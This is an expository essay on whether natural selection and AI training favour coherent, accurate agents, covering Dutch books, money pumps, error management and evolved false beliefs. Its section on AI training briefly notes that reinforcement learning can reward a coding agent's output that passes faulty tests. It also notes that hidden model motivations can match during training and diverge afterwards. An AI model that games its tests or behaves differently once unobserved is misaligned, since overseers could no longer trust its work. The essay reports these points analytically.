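# Does selection for accurate prediction and task success produce coherent agents?

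## Coherence, accuracy and what selection acts on

In the theory of rational belief and choice, coherence means internal consistency. An agent here is an animal, a person or an AI system that holds something like beliefs and makes choices. It is coherent if its beliefs obey the axioms of probability and one utility function can represent its preferences. Accuracy, which psychologists also call correspondence, is how well beliefs fit the world. Natural selection rewards survival and reproduction, and AI training rewards correct predictions and completed tasks. Neither rewards consistency directly, and researchers in philosophy, biology, psychology and machine learning disagree about whether it emerges anyway.

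### Coherent beliefs and accurate beliefs

A degree of belief, or credence, is a number that measures how confident an agent is in a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists three axioms for credences. No credence may be below 0, a logical truth must have credence 1, and if two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of their separate credences.

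The addition rule is the probability axiom that matters most in everyday cases. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) describes Joachim, who is 60% confident that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30% confident that she is an astrophysicist. Sarah can be an astrophysicist who is an activist or an astrophysicist who is not, so by the addition rule Joachim's credence that she is an astrophysicist should be the sum of his credences in those two possibilities. He gives 60% to the first, so the sum can be 30% only if he gives minus 30% to the second, and the axioms forbid negative credences.

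Coherent credences can still be inaccurate, because coherence constrains only how they relate to one another. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) give the example of beliefs about HIV. Someone who gives 99% to the claim that HIV does not cause AIDS, and 1% to the claim that it does, is coherent but wrong. Researchers estimate that some 330,000 people died because South Africa's Mbeki government held a similar belief and did not set up a treatment programme in time. Someone who gives 99.9% to the claim that HIV causes AIDS and 1% to its denial is incoherent, because the two credences add up to 100.9%, but would have started treatment.

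An incoherent weather forecast can be more accurate than a coherent one. If it rains, a forecaster who gave credence 0 to rain and 1 to no rain was completely wrong, though those credences are coherent. A colleague who gave 0.97 to rain and 0.07 to no rain was nearly right, even though the credences incoherently sum to 1.04. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors so that 0 is perfect, is 2 for the first forecaster and about 0.006 for the colleague.

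A perfectly accurate agent would, however, be coherent. It would give credence 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood, and these credences satisfy all three axioms because the truths about one world cannot contradict each other. An agent that is less than perfectly accurate can become more accurate without becoming more coherent.

### Coherent preferences

Transitivity, the best-known requirement on preferences, is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical defence of such requirements, gives an example of how easily an ordinary person might violate it. A coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in both cases prefers the cup with less sugar. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. These preferences violate transitivity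 because the drinker prefers one lump to two and two to three, but not one to three.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that adding a third option does not reverse the choice between the first two. Arkes and colleagues adapt an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a dinner guest politely declines the last apple in a fruit basket but would have taken one if there had been two. The extra apple reverses the choice between an apple and nothing, though the guest hardly seems irrational. Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the chooser's aims or norms.

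One reply is to describe the outcomes more finely. To a polite person, taking the last apple is different from taking one of two apples, and the reversal disappears once these count as different options. But unlimited redescription would make any behaviour count as coherent, including the coffee drinker's. *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore treats two outcomes as distinct only if an agent can rationally care about the difference. Anyone who measures incoherence, in people or in machines, must first decide which outcomes count as distinct, and the result depends on that decision.

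Expected utility theory combines several requirements on preference into one condition. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theory requires that some function u assigns a number to every outcome o in such a way that the agent finds prospect X at least as good as prospect Y exactly when

Σ p(o in X) · u(o) ≥ Σ p(o in Y) · u(o).

For prospects with finitely many outcomes, four axioms guarantee that such a function exists. Completeness requires the agent to rank any two prospects, even if only as a tie. Transitivity is the axiom the coffee drinker violates. Continuity rules out an outcome so important that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. Independence requires that if X is better than Y, a lottery ticket with X as a possible prize is better than the same ticket with Y in its place.

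The coffee drinker has no utility function, because u(one) would have to exceed u(two), u(two) exceed u(three), and u(three) exceed u(one). Arkes and colleagues describe another person without one, who chooses lottery A over lottery B but would sell A for $3 and B for no less than $5, which ranks B above A. The theory restricts only the pattern of preferences, so a person who wants only to collect bottle caps can satisfy it completely.

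### Dutch books and money pumps

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at an agent's stated probabilities, that together lose money whatever happens. In the example from 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020), someone pays $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if it rains today and $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. Both prices are fair to a person who assigns a probability of 0.5 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the buyer spends $1.10 and receives $1 whether or not it rains.

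In general, if an agent's betting prices violate the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices, called a Dutch book, guarantees a loss to one side. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if the prices obey the axioms. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti originated the argument, and de Finetti called credences "coherent" if they don't allow a Dutch book.

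A money pump is the counterpart, for preferences, of a Dutch book. It is a series of trades that an agent with inconsistent preferences would accept one at a time, but that leaves the agent worse off by its own standards. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. The academic would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because of the higher salary, and pays the dean $20 to swap contracts. The academic then pays another $20 for an associate professorship at $5,500, which has more prestige for slightly less pay, and a third $20 to return to the full professorship for the same reason. The academic now holds the original contract, is $60 poorer, and still prefers the assistant professorship, so the cycle can start again. A trader could exploit the lottery player above in much the same way, by selling the player B for $5,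 swapping it for A, which the player prefers, and buying A back for $3, at a profit of $2.

An academic who foresaw all the offers could escape this version by stopping at the assistant post, because taking the associate post would lead to buying back the full professorship at a loss. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a pump that works despite foresight. The dean first asks for a fee to leave the full professorship in place. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer the associate post, and if the academic refuses that too, the assistant post. The academic reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would choose the assistant post over the full professorship. Refusing the associate post would therefore lead to the assistant post, and since the academic prefers the associate post, they would accept it. The present choice is then between the associate post and the full professorship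 less a fee. The academic prefers the second, and so pays to keep a contract they could have kept for free.

Both devices show only that an incoherent agent is vulnerable to loss. The agent can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a bookmaker who took the opposite side of the same bets would hand the agent a sure gain. A philosopher can treat a merely possible loss as a symptom of irrationality, but a loss must actually occur to affect which agents survive or how a training run adjusts a network.

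johnswentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, brought the two concerns together by asking what kinds of agent natural selection, machine-learning training or economic profitability will favour. The post counts the Dutch book and coherence theorems as partial answers. They establish that some other strategy does better than the incoherent one, so that, all else equal, one would expect selection to arrive at it. The author also thinks that the theorems rest on assumptions too strong for real agents, humans especially, and whether they apply to AI systems is in dispute.

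### Selection as a general process

Selection in the broad sense is any process that keeps or strengthens variants according to a measure of success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out the biological version, which the biologist Richard Lewontin gave in 1970. It has three conditions: individuals differ, different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents pass their fitness on to their offspring. In Darwin's example, wolves with longer legs catch more prey, starve less often and leave more long-legged young. The conditions aren't specific to genes, and scholars have extended them to the spread of cultural habits and to the immune system. They also fit a person who tries several ways of choosing and keeps the one that works best.

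The Price equation, an accounting identity from evolutionary biology, makes the scheme exact. Let θ be a trait and w the relative fitness of its bearer, scaled to average 1. Then

change in average θ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ).

The covariance is the part due to selection, and the second term is the part due to changes in the trait between parent and offspring. Suppose half the wolves in a population have 70 cm legs and half have 80 cm legs. Suppose also that the short-legged wolves leave 0.8 times the average number of young, the long-legged wolves leave 1.2 times the average, and the young inherit leg length exactly. The average leg length rises from 75 to 76 cm, and the covariance equals this 1 cm increase. If both groups left equal numbers of young, the covariance would be zero and the average would not change.

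From this identity Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derived a single formula that covers natural selection, Bayesian updating and the common training algorithms for neural networks:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

Here f is the slope of performance with respect to each trait or parameter. M converts that slope into a change in the traits or parameters; in biology, it is the matrix of variances and covariances among traits. The term b covers momentum and similar biases, and ξ is random noise. Frank presents the formula as a way of partitioning change, not as an empirical hypothesis. It justifies describing evolution and training in the same terms, but gives no reason to expect them to produce similar agents.

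Neural networks mostly improve by gradient descent, which can be described as selection even though no variants compete. An algorithm calculates how the loss, a measure of error, would change with each of the network's numerical weights, and then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a single network whose weights undergo small random mutations. Their procedure keeps any mutation that lowers the loss, and keeps one that raises it by ΔU with probability e^(−βΔU), so a larger β makes harmful mutations less likely to be kept. They proved that as the mutations shrink, this procedure becomes gradient descent plus random noise, and that the noise cancels on average over many runs. The proof covers the simplest mutation scheme and not, for instance, populations of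 interacting networks, but it is enough to show that selection does not require a population.

Developers build language models in stages, starting with pretraining. The model receives existing text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or word fragment. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually followed, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's technical account of a 2026 model, lists public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data as training material. In this form of selection, the variants are small changes to the current weights, prediction loss measures their success, and the weight update retains the successful ones. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*,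 an update on one passage strengthens both the narrow patterns that fit only that passage and the general ones that would have helped to predict it. General patterns apply to more text, so they gain more in total.

Reinforcement learning on task reward comes later and trains the model on its own output. The model attempts a task many times. A grader, test or user scores the attempts, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The variation is now among the attempts, the score defines success, and retention is again a change in the weights. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a rating from a second model. On this account, training strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded behaviour, even if a faulty test gave the reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*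 (2026) attributes recent capability gains increasingly to the stages after pretraining and to extra computing power at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data in pretraining.

### How an incoherence can fare

If we treat the degree of inconsistency as a trait, Frank's formula also helps us work out what selection can do to it.

Selection may penalise inconsistency directly, meaning that the inconsistency itself worsens the score when everything else is held fixed. The corresponding entry in f is then nonzero. For example, a trader who must buy rain tickets at $0.50 and no-rain tickets at $0.60 from anyone who offers them loses ten cents a round until the prices change or the money runs out. The effect can also have the opposite sign, in which case selection strengthens an inconsistent habit because it improves the score.

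The inconsistency may instead disappear as a by-product. It does not affect the score, but it covaries with something that does, so selection on that other trait also changes the inconsistency through the covariances in M. For example, a novice forecaster might start with 0.5 for rain and 0.6 for no rain, and correct each number separately against a tally of past days. If it rains on three days in ten, the numbers drift towards 0.3 and 0.7 and end up adding to 1, although nobody checked the sum.

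In other cases, selection may never test an inconsistency. The coffee drinker, for example, may never meet anyone who charges for swapping cups. Arkes and colleagues point out that n beliefs form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 499,500 pairs for a thousand beliefs. Few situations in life or in training depend on any given pair, so some conflicts will probably go untested. Reward also cannot act on differences that do not show in behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that different motivations inside a model can produce the same conduct throughout training and very different conduct afterwards. Similarly, an inconsistency that no training task brings out can persist without penalty until circumstances change and something depends on it.

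The answer may differ between natural selection, human learning, prediction loss and task reward, and within each it may differ between beliefs and preferences. The following sections cover, for each process in turn, which inconsistencies it penalises, removes as a side effect, or leaves in place.

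## Whether natural selection favours true beliefs

Several philosophers have held that evolution makes beliefs mostly true. *The selective advantage of representing correctly* (Nanay, 2023) quotes W. V. Quine's 1969 remark that creatures with thoroughly bad inductions have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die out". Jerry Fodor made a similar claim about elementary logic in 1981, and Daniel Dennett wrote in 1987 that selection "guarantees that most of an organism's beliefs will be true". Ruth Millikan also defended a version of this view, though Nanay notes that she was well aware of the main objection to it.

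Boudry and Vlerick (2014) argue in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth* that selection favours true beliefs. Organisms must interact with their environment to survive and reproduce. In animals that have beliefs, those beliefs guide this interaction and so affect fitness. True beliefs are generally better guides than false ones. For example, an early human who believes that tigers are dangerous will outlive one who believes that they are docile pets. Beliefs also have a physical basis in the brain, so selection can weed out the neural structures that produce false ones. If selection is the main force in evolution, animals' beliefs should be mostly true.

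The argument concerns the mechanisms that produce beliefs, because a single true belief may not benefit whoever holds it. In Nanay's example, someone correctly believes that a tiger is near but also believes that tigers love to be teased. But a reliable mechanism, one that generally yields true beliefs, could spread through a population.

*Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich 1985) describes an extension of this argument, which Stich finds hinted at in Dennett's work. It holds that if any strategy that generally yields true beliefs is rational, then selection favours rational inference, and psychologists who report widespread irrationality must have misread their results. Stich rejected both the extension and the original argument, and developed his objections in his book *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990).

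### When errors differ in cost

Some mistakes are far more harmful than others, so a method that is often wrong can be fitter than one that is usually right. Stephens (2001), in *When is it Selectively Advantageous to Have True Beliefs?*, called this the "better safe than sorry" argument.

Suppose 10% of the plants a forager might eat are poisonous. Eating a poisonous plant reduces fitness by 100 units, and skipping a good one reduces it by 1. A balanced rule misclassifies 5% of each kind. A cautious rule misclassifies none of the poisonous plants but 40% of the good ones.

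| | Balanced rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all plants misjudged | 5% | 36% |
| Share of "poisonous" judgements that are right | 68% | 22% |
| Average loss from poison eaten | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average loss from good plants skipped | 0.045 | 0.36 |
| Total loss per plant | 0.545 | 0.36 |

The cautious rule is wrong about seven times as often but does less harm overall. This advantage disappears if eating poison is less than 63 times as harmful as skipping a meal. Dennett replied to Stich that selection for false beliefs is possible but rare. Its rarity seems doubtful for beliefs about poisons and predators, where one mistake can kill and the opposite mistake means only a missed snack, but is more plausible for beliefs with lower stakes.

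A model in Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, helps to locate the source of the advantage. A claim is true with probability p. An animal gains b₁ by believing the claim when it is true, and b₂ by disbelieving it when it is false. If e₁ and e₂ are the probabilities of error in the two cases, the animal's expected loss, compared with one that never errs, is

p · b₁ · e₁ + (1 − p) · b₂ · e₂.

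Lowering either error rate while the other stays fixed always increases fitness, so the fittest possible animal makes no mistakes. The cautious forager does better only because it avoids a few serious errors by making many minor ones. Psychologists study such trade-offs as error management.

Stich's example comes from an experiment in which John Garcia and colleagues gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. After a single episode, the rats avoided that flavour. Other laboratories found the same effect even when the radiation came as much as 12 hours after the meal. The rats did not learn to avoid the cage, or food pellets of a distinctive size. If they inferred that the flavour had made them ill, they were wrong, because the cause was radiation. Stich suspected that wild rats are usually wrong too, since many illnesses come from infections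 that food does not carry. He had no data on this but thought he didn't need any, because a biologist would not be puzzled to learn that selection had produced a habit of inference that is usually wrong.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguished two kinds of reliability. Cartesian reliability is the probability that a claim is true given that the animal believes it, and Jamesian reliability is the probability that the animal believes a claim given that it is true. For the claim that a plant is poisonous, the cautious rule has a Jamesian reliability of 100% but a Cartesian reliability of only 22%. The balanced rule has a Jamesian reliability of 95% and a Cartesian reliability of 68%. Nanay concludes that selection does not favour either kind in every environment. The best balance can also differ within one animal, which may do well to see predators that are not there but to be strict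 about what counts as food.

In *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, Wilkins and Griffiths object to setting truth against fitness. They argue that tracking the truth is one way to become fitter, as efficient breathing is, so the two are not competing explanations of why a trait evolved. On their definition, an animal tracks truth optimally if it gets as much relevant truth as its resources and abilities allow and tolerates no more error than it needs to. The cautious forager meets this definition if no better rule is available, because it survives by detecting real poison. Their account therefore explains why cognition evolved to respond to the world, but it allows most of an animal's beliefs on a subject to be false.

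### What accuracy costs and what selection can reach

Accuracy also takes time and energy. Wilkins and Griffiths point out that the human brain makes up about 2% of body mass but uses about 20% of the body's oxygen. Energy used to form better beliefs can't be used to make eggs or sperm or to repair tissue. In the foraging example, a very careful rule that misjudged only 1% of plants of each kind would lose 0.109 per plant, 0.251 less than the cautious rule loses. If the extra inspection reduced fitness by more than 0.251 per plant, the cautious rule would still be fitter.

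In his 1990 book, Stich also attacked the assumption that selection is the main force in evolution and produces the best design. In a small population, a less fit variant can become universal by chance (genetic drift). Selection can also act only on variants that exist. Roche and Sober illustrate this with two biologists' joke that zebras would do well to repel lions with machine guns but never evolved any. Inheritance can also stop the best design from becoming universal. If the most reliable mechanism required two different versions of a gene, on average half the offspring of two parents who had it would lack it.

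Even a reliable mechanism may work only in the setting where it evolved. Stich describes a toad that learns from one bad experience not to eat a noxious millipede, but keeps swallowing airgun pellets rolled past it until it is full. Treating small moving objects as food usually works for toads, but not when the objects are pellets. Stich thinks people apply their habits of inference too widely in the same way, so a strategy that generally produces true beliefs may still be irrational where they use it. He also warns against defining a rational strategy as whatever selection favours, because the optimistic argument would then be true by definition and no longer be a reply to the psychologists.

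Feldman (1988) argues in *Rationality, Reliability, and Natural Selection* that some of Stich's criticisms fail because they depend on unsubstantiated interpretations of psychological experiments. A rat that avoids a flavour, for example, may believe that the flavour causes illness, may believe only that it might, or may feel disgust without holding either belief. The rat has a false belief only on the first interpretation. Stich considers the possibility that the rats have aversions rather than beliefs, and replies that selection could produce mistaken beliefs just as it produces needless aversions. His reply refutes the claim that selection is guaranteed to favour reliable inference, but it does not establish that evolved animals have many false beliefs.

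Feldman nevertheless rejects the optimistic argument for two reasons of his own. We might not use rational strategies even if they are advantageous, and selection need not favour only, or even mainly, reliable strategies.

### When one belief guides many decisions

The examples so far treat a belief as a switch for a single action. The philosopher Kim Sterelny calls such switches detection systems, because they lead directly from a cue to a response. *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett, 2015) explains that Sterelny thinks belief-like states developed from detection systems. A belief-like state is sensitive to more aspects of the environment and can contribute to a wider range of behaviour. Sterelny calls this wider range response breadth.

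An animal with both beliefs and desires can be cautious without believing anything false. Roche and Sober leave desires out of their model and refer to Stephens for the complications they introduce, one of which the foraging example illustrates. The cautious rule flags 46 of every 100 plants, and 10 of those 46 are poisonous. Suppose the forager has an accurate credence of 22% that a flagged plant is poisonous, instead of believing outright that it is. Eating the plant then has an expected loss of about 22, and skipping it has an expected loss of less than 1, so the forager still refuses the plant. It should refuse any plant with more than a 1 in 101 chance of being poisonous.

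The difference between a false belief and an accurate credence begins to matter when the forager uses either one for another decision. Suppose the forager also hunts with poisoned darts and must decide whether to put each plant's juice on a dart. The forager loses 1 unit by wasting a dart on harmless juice, and also loses 1 by passing over a useful poison.

| What guides both decisions | Loss from eating | Loss from darts | Total |
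|---|---|---|---|
| Outright belief from the balanced rule | 0.545 | 0.05 | 0.595 |
| Outright belief from the cautious rule | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Accurate credence from the cautious rule's evidence | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

Of the two outright beliefs, the cautious one was better for eating, but it is now worse because it leads the forager to coat many darts with harmless juice. The accurate credence of 22% does best. With it, the forager neither eats the plant nor relies on it as poison, so its only dart losses come from the poisonous plants it passes over.

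A bias that suits one decision can therefore harm another, while an accurate credence lets an animal adjust how much confidence it requires for each decision to the losses at stake. This is a reason to expect selection to favour accuracy in beliefs with many uses. The reason is weaker when one use matters far more than the rest. If the loss from a mistake about darts were less than about 0.6, the outright cautious belief would again do better than the balanced one. An animal that cannot represent degrees of confidence, or cannot weigh them against what is at stake, may also have to build caution into its beliefs.

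Beliefs also differ in how finely they divide the world, and a finer division can increase fitness even if it leads to many more errors. Roche and Sober compare two frogs that encounter both flies and airgun pellets. The first frog believes either that "a fly or a pellet" is present or that neither is. It is never wrong, but it eats every fly and every pellet. The second frog tries to tell flies from pellets and makes mistakes. Suppose the object is a fly one time in eight and a pellet five times in eight, and that eating a fly adds 2 units of fitness while eating a pellet subtracts 80. Even if the second frog confuses the two 90% of the time, it avoids a tenth of the pellets, which saves it 5 units per encounter on average, and it loses only 0.225 units by missing flies. It is therefore much fitter than the first frog, despite having many more false beliefs.

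Nanay thinks that selection favours accuracy without exception in one class of mental states. To pick up an apple, an animal must represent where the apple is, how large it is and how much force will lift it. Nanay calls these pragmatic representations, and they are probably unconscious and quite unlike ordinary beliefs. An animal may have little need to tell black from blue, but it needs to locate an apple wherever the apple is. If it reliably detects an object at every position, it cannot often assign an object to the wrong position, so the trade-off between Jamesian and Cartesian reliability disappears. The argument is strongest where misses in every direction are equally bad. It is weaker for an animal leaping across a ravine, which may survive jumping too far but not falling short, and so could benefit from overestimating the gap.

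### Plantinga's claim that selection ignores truth

Alvin Plantinga went further than Stich. He argued that if unguided evolution shaped our minds, we have no reason to trust any of our beliefs, because evolution rewarded useful behaviour and the beliefs behind that behaviour could be false. His target was naturalism, the view that there are no gods or other supernatural beings. People who accept both evolution and naturalism would have a reason to doubt everything they believe, including those two views. In his best-known example, a prehistoric man called Paul wants to pet a tiger but believes that the best way to do so is to run away from it, so he survives.

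Paul's errors cancel out in this one encounter. If he applied the same idea to a goat he wanted to catch, he would run away from the goat too. Plantinga could give him a separate false belief about goats, but then the errors would have to cancel out in every new combination of beliefs and desires. It is hard to see what mechanism could reliably produce errors that cancel this way.

Plantinga points out that many creatures find food and escape predators without having beliefs. Boudry and Vlerick agree, but deny that an animal that relies on beliefs to do these things could therefore manage with false ones. Similarly, a bird whose ancestors came to rely on flight needs wings that work, even though most organisms live perfectly well without wings.

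Plantinga also argues that a brain state would move the muscles in the same way if its content were different, so content makes no difference to survival. Boudry and Vlerick reply that a state's content depends on what the state does, so no one can assign it at will. If someone swaps the caps on the 3 and 4 keys of a calculator, the key now marked 4 still enters a 3, because its place in the circuit determines which number it stands for. Similarly, if an animal wants not to be bitten and believes that running away would help, a state that does nothing to make it avoid a snake cannot be the belief that the snake is dangerous.

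In another version, Plantinga holds a belief's content fixed and observes that the belief causes the same action whether it is true or false. Boudry and Vlerick accept this, but point out that the result of the action still depends on whether the belief is true. Someone who believes that a mushroom is safe will eat it whether or not it is safe, but will benefit only if it is.

Their last reply, about scientific beliefs, is that even if unaided intuition is unreliable, the theory of evolution rests on instruments, mathematics and the work of many people over generations, who can check their intuitions against observation. The theory overturned the intuitive idea that each species has a fixed essence.

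These replies refute the claim that truth makes no difference to selection. They do not rule out the cautious forager, and Boudry and Vlerick accept that the resources accuracy requires, errors with unequal consequences, and unfamiliar environments can all produce false beliefs. The link between selection and truth also depends on the subject of the belief. Wilkins and Griffiths think that it holds for everyday beliefs about physical surroundings and extends indirectly to science, but not to religion, where none of the leading evolutionary accounts refers to whether the beliefs are true.

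### From reliable beliefs to consistent ones

Most of these arguments concern whether beliefs are true, not whether they are consistent with one another. The exceptions are Fodor's remark about logic and a separate argument of Dennett's, which Stich also discusses. Dennett argues that we can describe a creature as having beliefs only if we treat it as rational. On this view, we cannot give a stable description of a person with contradictory beliefs. Stich replies that we easily describe people who contradict themselves, as long as we can imagine making the same mistake. In any case, Dennett's argument is about how we interpret creatures, and it does not identify a way for selection to remove their contradictions.

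Selection for reliability can remove some contradictions as a by-product. If two mechanisms answer the same yes-or-no question and each is wrong 5% of the time, they disagree at most 10% of the time, because one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. Their rate of disagreement therefore falls towards zero as their error rates do.

A large set of reliable beliefs can still be inconsistent. Suppose someone believes 100 unrelated claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, and also believes that at least one of them is false. These 101 beliefs cannot all be true. Yet the last belief has a 99.4% chance of being true, so giving it up would make the person more consistent but less accurate. The conflict arises because the beliefs are all-or-nothing. A person who instead gave each claim a credence of 95%, and gave 99.4% to the claim that at least one is false, would be coherent.

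Separate mechanisms can disagree much more often if selection has adapted them to different losses from error. If the forager uses the cautious rule for eating and the balanced rule for darts, the total loss is 0.36 + 0.05 = 0.41, which is lower than for any arrangement in the table above. But the cautious rule flags 46 plants in every 100 as poisonous and the balanced rule only 14, so the mechanism for eating must class at least 32 plants as poisonous that the mechanism for darts classes as harmless.

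Most of this disagreement would not show in behaviour. A forager that neither eats a plant nor puts it on a dart acts just like one with a single credence of 22%. The contradiction appears only when the forager eats a plant and also uses it as poison, because no single credence could justify both. How often this happens depends on how the errors of the two rules overlap, but it happens with at most 4.5 plants in every 100.

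A forager that combined the evidence from both mechanisms into one accurate credence could do at least as well, since it could still make the same decisions as the two mechanisms. But combining evidence takes time and neural tissue, and selection would favour it only if better decisions increased fitness by more than these demands reduced it. Selection for success at each task therefore does not require the mechanisms to agree.

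Some psychologists think the human mind has this kind of structure. According to Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet, in *Rethinking Rationality*, evolutionary psychologists describe the mind as a large collection of modules, each adapted to a problem that hunter-gatherers repeatedly faced. These psychologists predict that people will reason well about a problem presented in a form that suits a module, and badly about the same problem in another form.

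Stich reports a result that fits this prediction. Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird showed students four half-covered cards and asked which they needed to uncover to test the rule that a card with a circle on the left has a circle on the right. Only 5 of 128 students answered correctly, but 22 of 24 people answered correctly when a rule of the same logical form concerned the postage on sealed envelopes. Samuels and colleagues note that people do well on some versions of the task and badly on others without any obvious pattern, and that the evolutionary explanation is controversial.

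People also violate the probability axioms in ordinary judgements, as Joachim did with his credences about Sarah. Samuels and colleagues describe a questionnaire that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave to 93 people just after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980. Of the 93, 68% thought it more probable that Reagan would support unwed mothers and cut aid to local governments than that he would support unwed mothers at all. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people make similar errors because they judge probability by resemblance to a stereotype. This shortcut may often identify the more likely of two unrelated events, and so survive selection, even though it produces incoherent probabilities when one event includes the other.

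## Whether natural selection favours some false beliefs

The cautious forager's false beliefs are only a side effect of the caution that keeps it safe. McKay and Dennett, in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), asked whether any false beliefs help the people who hold them, so that selection would favour the errors themselves. They presumed that true beliefs generally help people survive and reproduce, but found one likely exception in people's flattering beliefs about themselves, their families and their prospects.

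### Tests for an evolved misbelief

A misbelief here means a belief that is false, or at least wrong in some detail. Some misbeliefs come from a breakdown in the machinery that forms beliefs, and others arise while it works normally. For example, a breakdown can cause a delusion in which patients take their own reflection for a stranger. One such patient had trouble processing faces, and another could not understand mirrors. Other people have these impairments without the delusion, so researchers think the patients also had a second fault, which stopped them from rejecting an implausible explanation. By contrast, the machinery may be working normally in someone who believes a skilful liar.

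Most misbeliefs of the normal kind are side effects that selection has not removed. McKay and Dennett set three tests for deciding whether selection favoured a misbelief. One is that the benefit must be systematic, because selection cannot act on one-off luck. Stich imagined a man called Harry who correctly believed that his flight left at 7:45, caught it and died when it crashed. A false belief that it left at 8:45 would have saved him, but it would not have reflected a useful habit that his descendants could inherit.

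The misbelief must also be a real belief, not just a cautious policy such as "when in doubt, run". Finally, the misbelief itself must help, not only the system that produces it. A smoke detector that gives some false alarms is better than one that misses fires, but the false alarms are a by-product, because a detector that caught every fire without them would be better still.

### Why caution does not require false beliefs

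Error management theory, which the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed in 2000, is the best-known reason to expect evolved errors. It applies the "better safe than sorry" argument to human psychology, and predicts that people will lean towards whichever mistake regularly did less harm to our ancestors. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) gave the theory a mathematical form and applied it to many known biases. For example, men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest, and women tend to underestimate men's willingness to commit.

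The basic calculation generalises the threshold at which the forager should refuse a plant. Suppose an animal thinks there is a probability p that a predator is near. Fleeing from nothing costs F, and failing to flee from a real predator costs M. Staying has an expected cost of p · M and fleeing has an expected cost of (1 − p) · F, so the animal should flee when

p > F / (F + M).

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 99, an animal should flee whenever the probability of a predator is above 1%. An animal that accurately estimates the probability at 5% should therefore flee, because the expected harm is 4.95 if it stays and only 0.95 if it flees. Nineteen out of twenty such flights will be needless, even though the animal has believed nothing false. Even a modest difference in harm lowers the threshold considerably, from 50% when the two errors are equally harmful to 20% when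 a miss is four times as harmful.

Haselton and Nettle do the same calculation in terms of evidence. Suppose sticks outnumber snakes nine to one, and missing a snake is 50 times as harmful as retreating needlessly. A person should then retreat even from a shape that sticks produce more than five times as often as snakes do. Such a shape has about a 2% chance of being a snake, which is the threshold the formula gives. They count this retreat as a bias towards believing that a snake is present, because they define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". On that definition, someone who correctly puts the chance of a snake at 2% and steps back anyway has adopted a false belief.

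McKay and Dennett reject this way of inferring beliefs from behaviour. People look before they cross a road even when they are almost sure that no car is coming. If they had to bet their lives on whether the road was clear, they would bet that it was. They believe that there might be a car, which is true.

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, distinguish two kinds of bias. Behaviour is biased if one type of error outnumbers the other. Cognition is biased if beliefs depart systematically from those that Bayesian reasoning would support on the same evidence. They imagine a man who will approach any woman if he thinks the chance that she is interested exceeds 1%. If he knows that 2% of women are interested in him, he will approach every woman he meets and be rejected 98% of the time. His behaviour is extremely biased even though his beliefs are accurate. Johnson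 and colleagues (2013) defend both kinds of bias, and observe that people sometimes mistake sticks for snakes but rarely mistake snakes for sticks. An observer with accurate beliefs would act the same way if he had a low threshold for treating an object as a snake.

Observers also cannot easily infer the cause of cautious behaviour. In a model by McKay and Efferson, a person becomes more cautious after raising any of three estimates: the probability of danger, the harm from missing it, or the probability that different errors are unequally harmful. Only some of these changes involve a mistake about the danger. Efferson, McKay and Fehr add in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* that people may also make harmful choices because they copy the choices they see most often.

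A false belief would be useful only if something prevented an animal from acting well on an accurate one. Suppose an animal should flee whenever the chance of a predator exceeds 1%, but can flee only from dangers it considers more likely than not. If it multiplied the odds of a predator by 99, an accurate 1% would become 50% and an accurate 5% would become about 84%, so it would flee on exactly the right occasions. Haselton and Buss pointed out that selection may have produced such a bias even if a more accurate solution was possible in principle. In *Our Evolving Beliefs About Evolved Misbelief* (2009), their reply to critics, McKay and Dennett agreed that whether it did is an empirical question. They thought the question would stay open until researchers could compare the demands that self-deception and better policies place on a brain.

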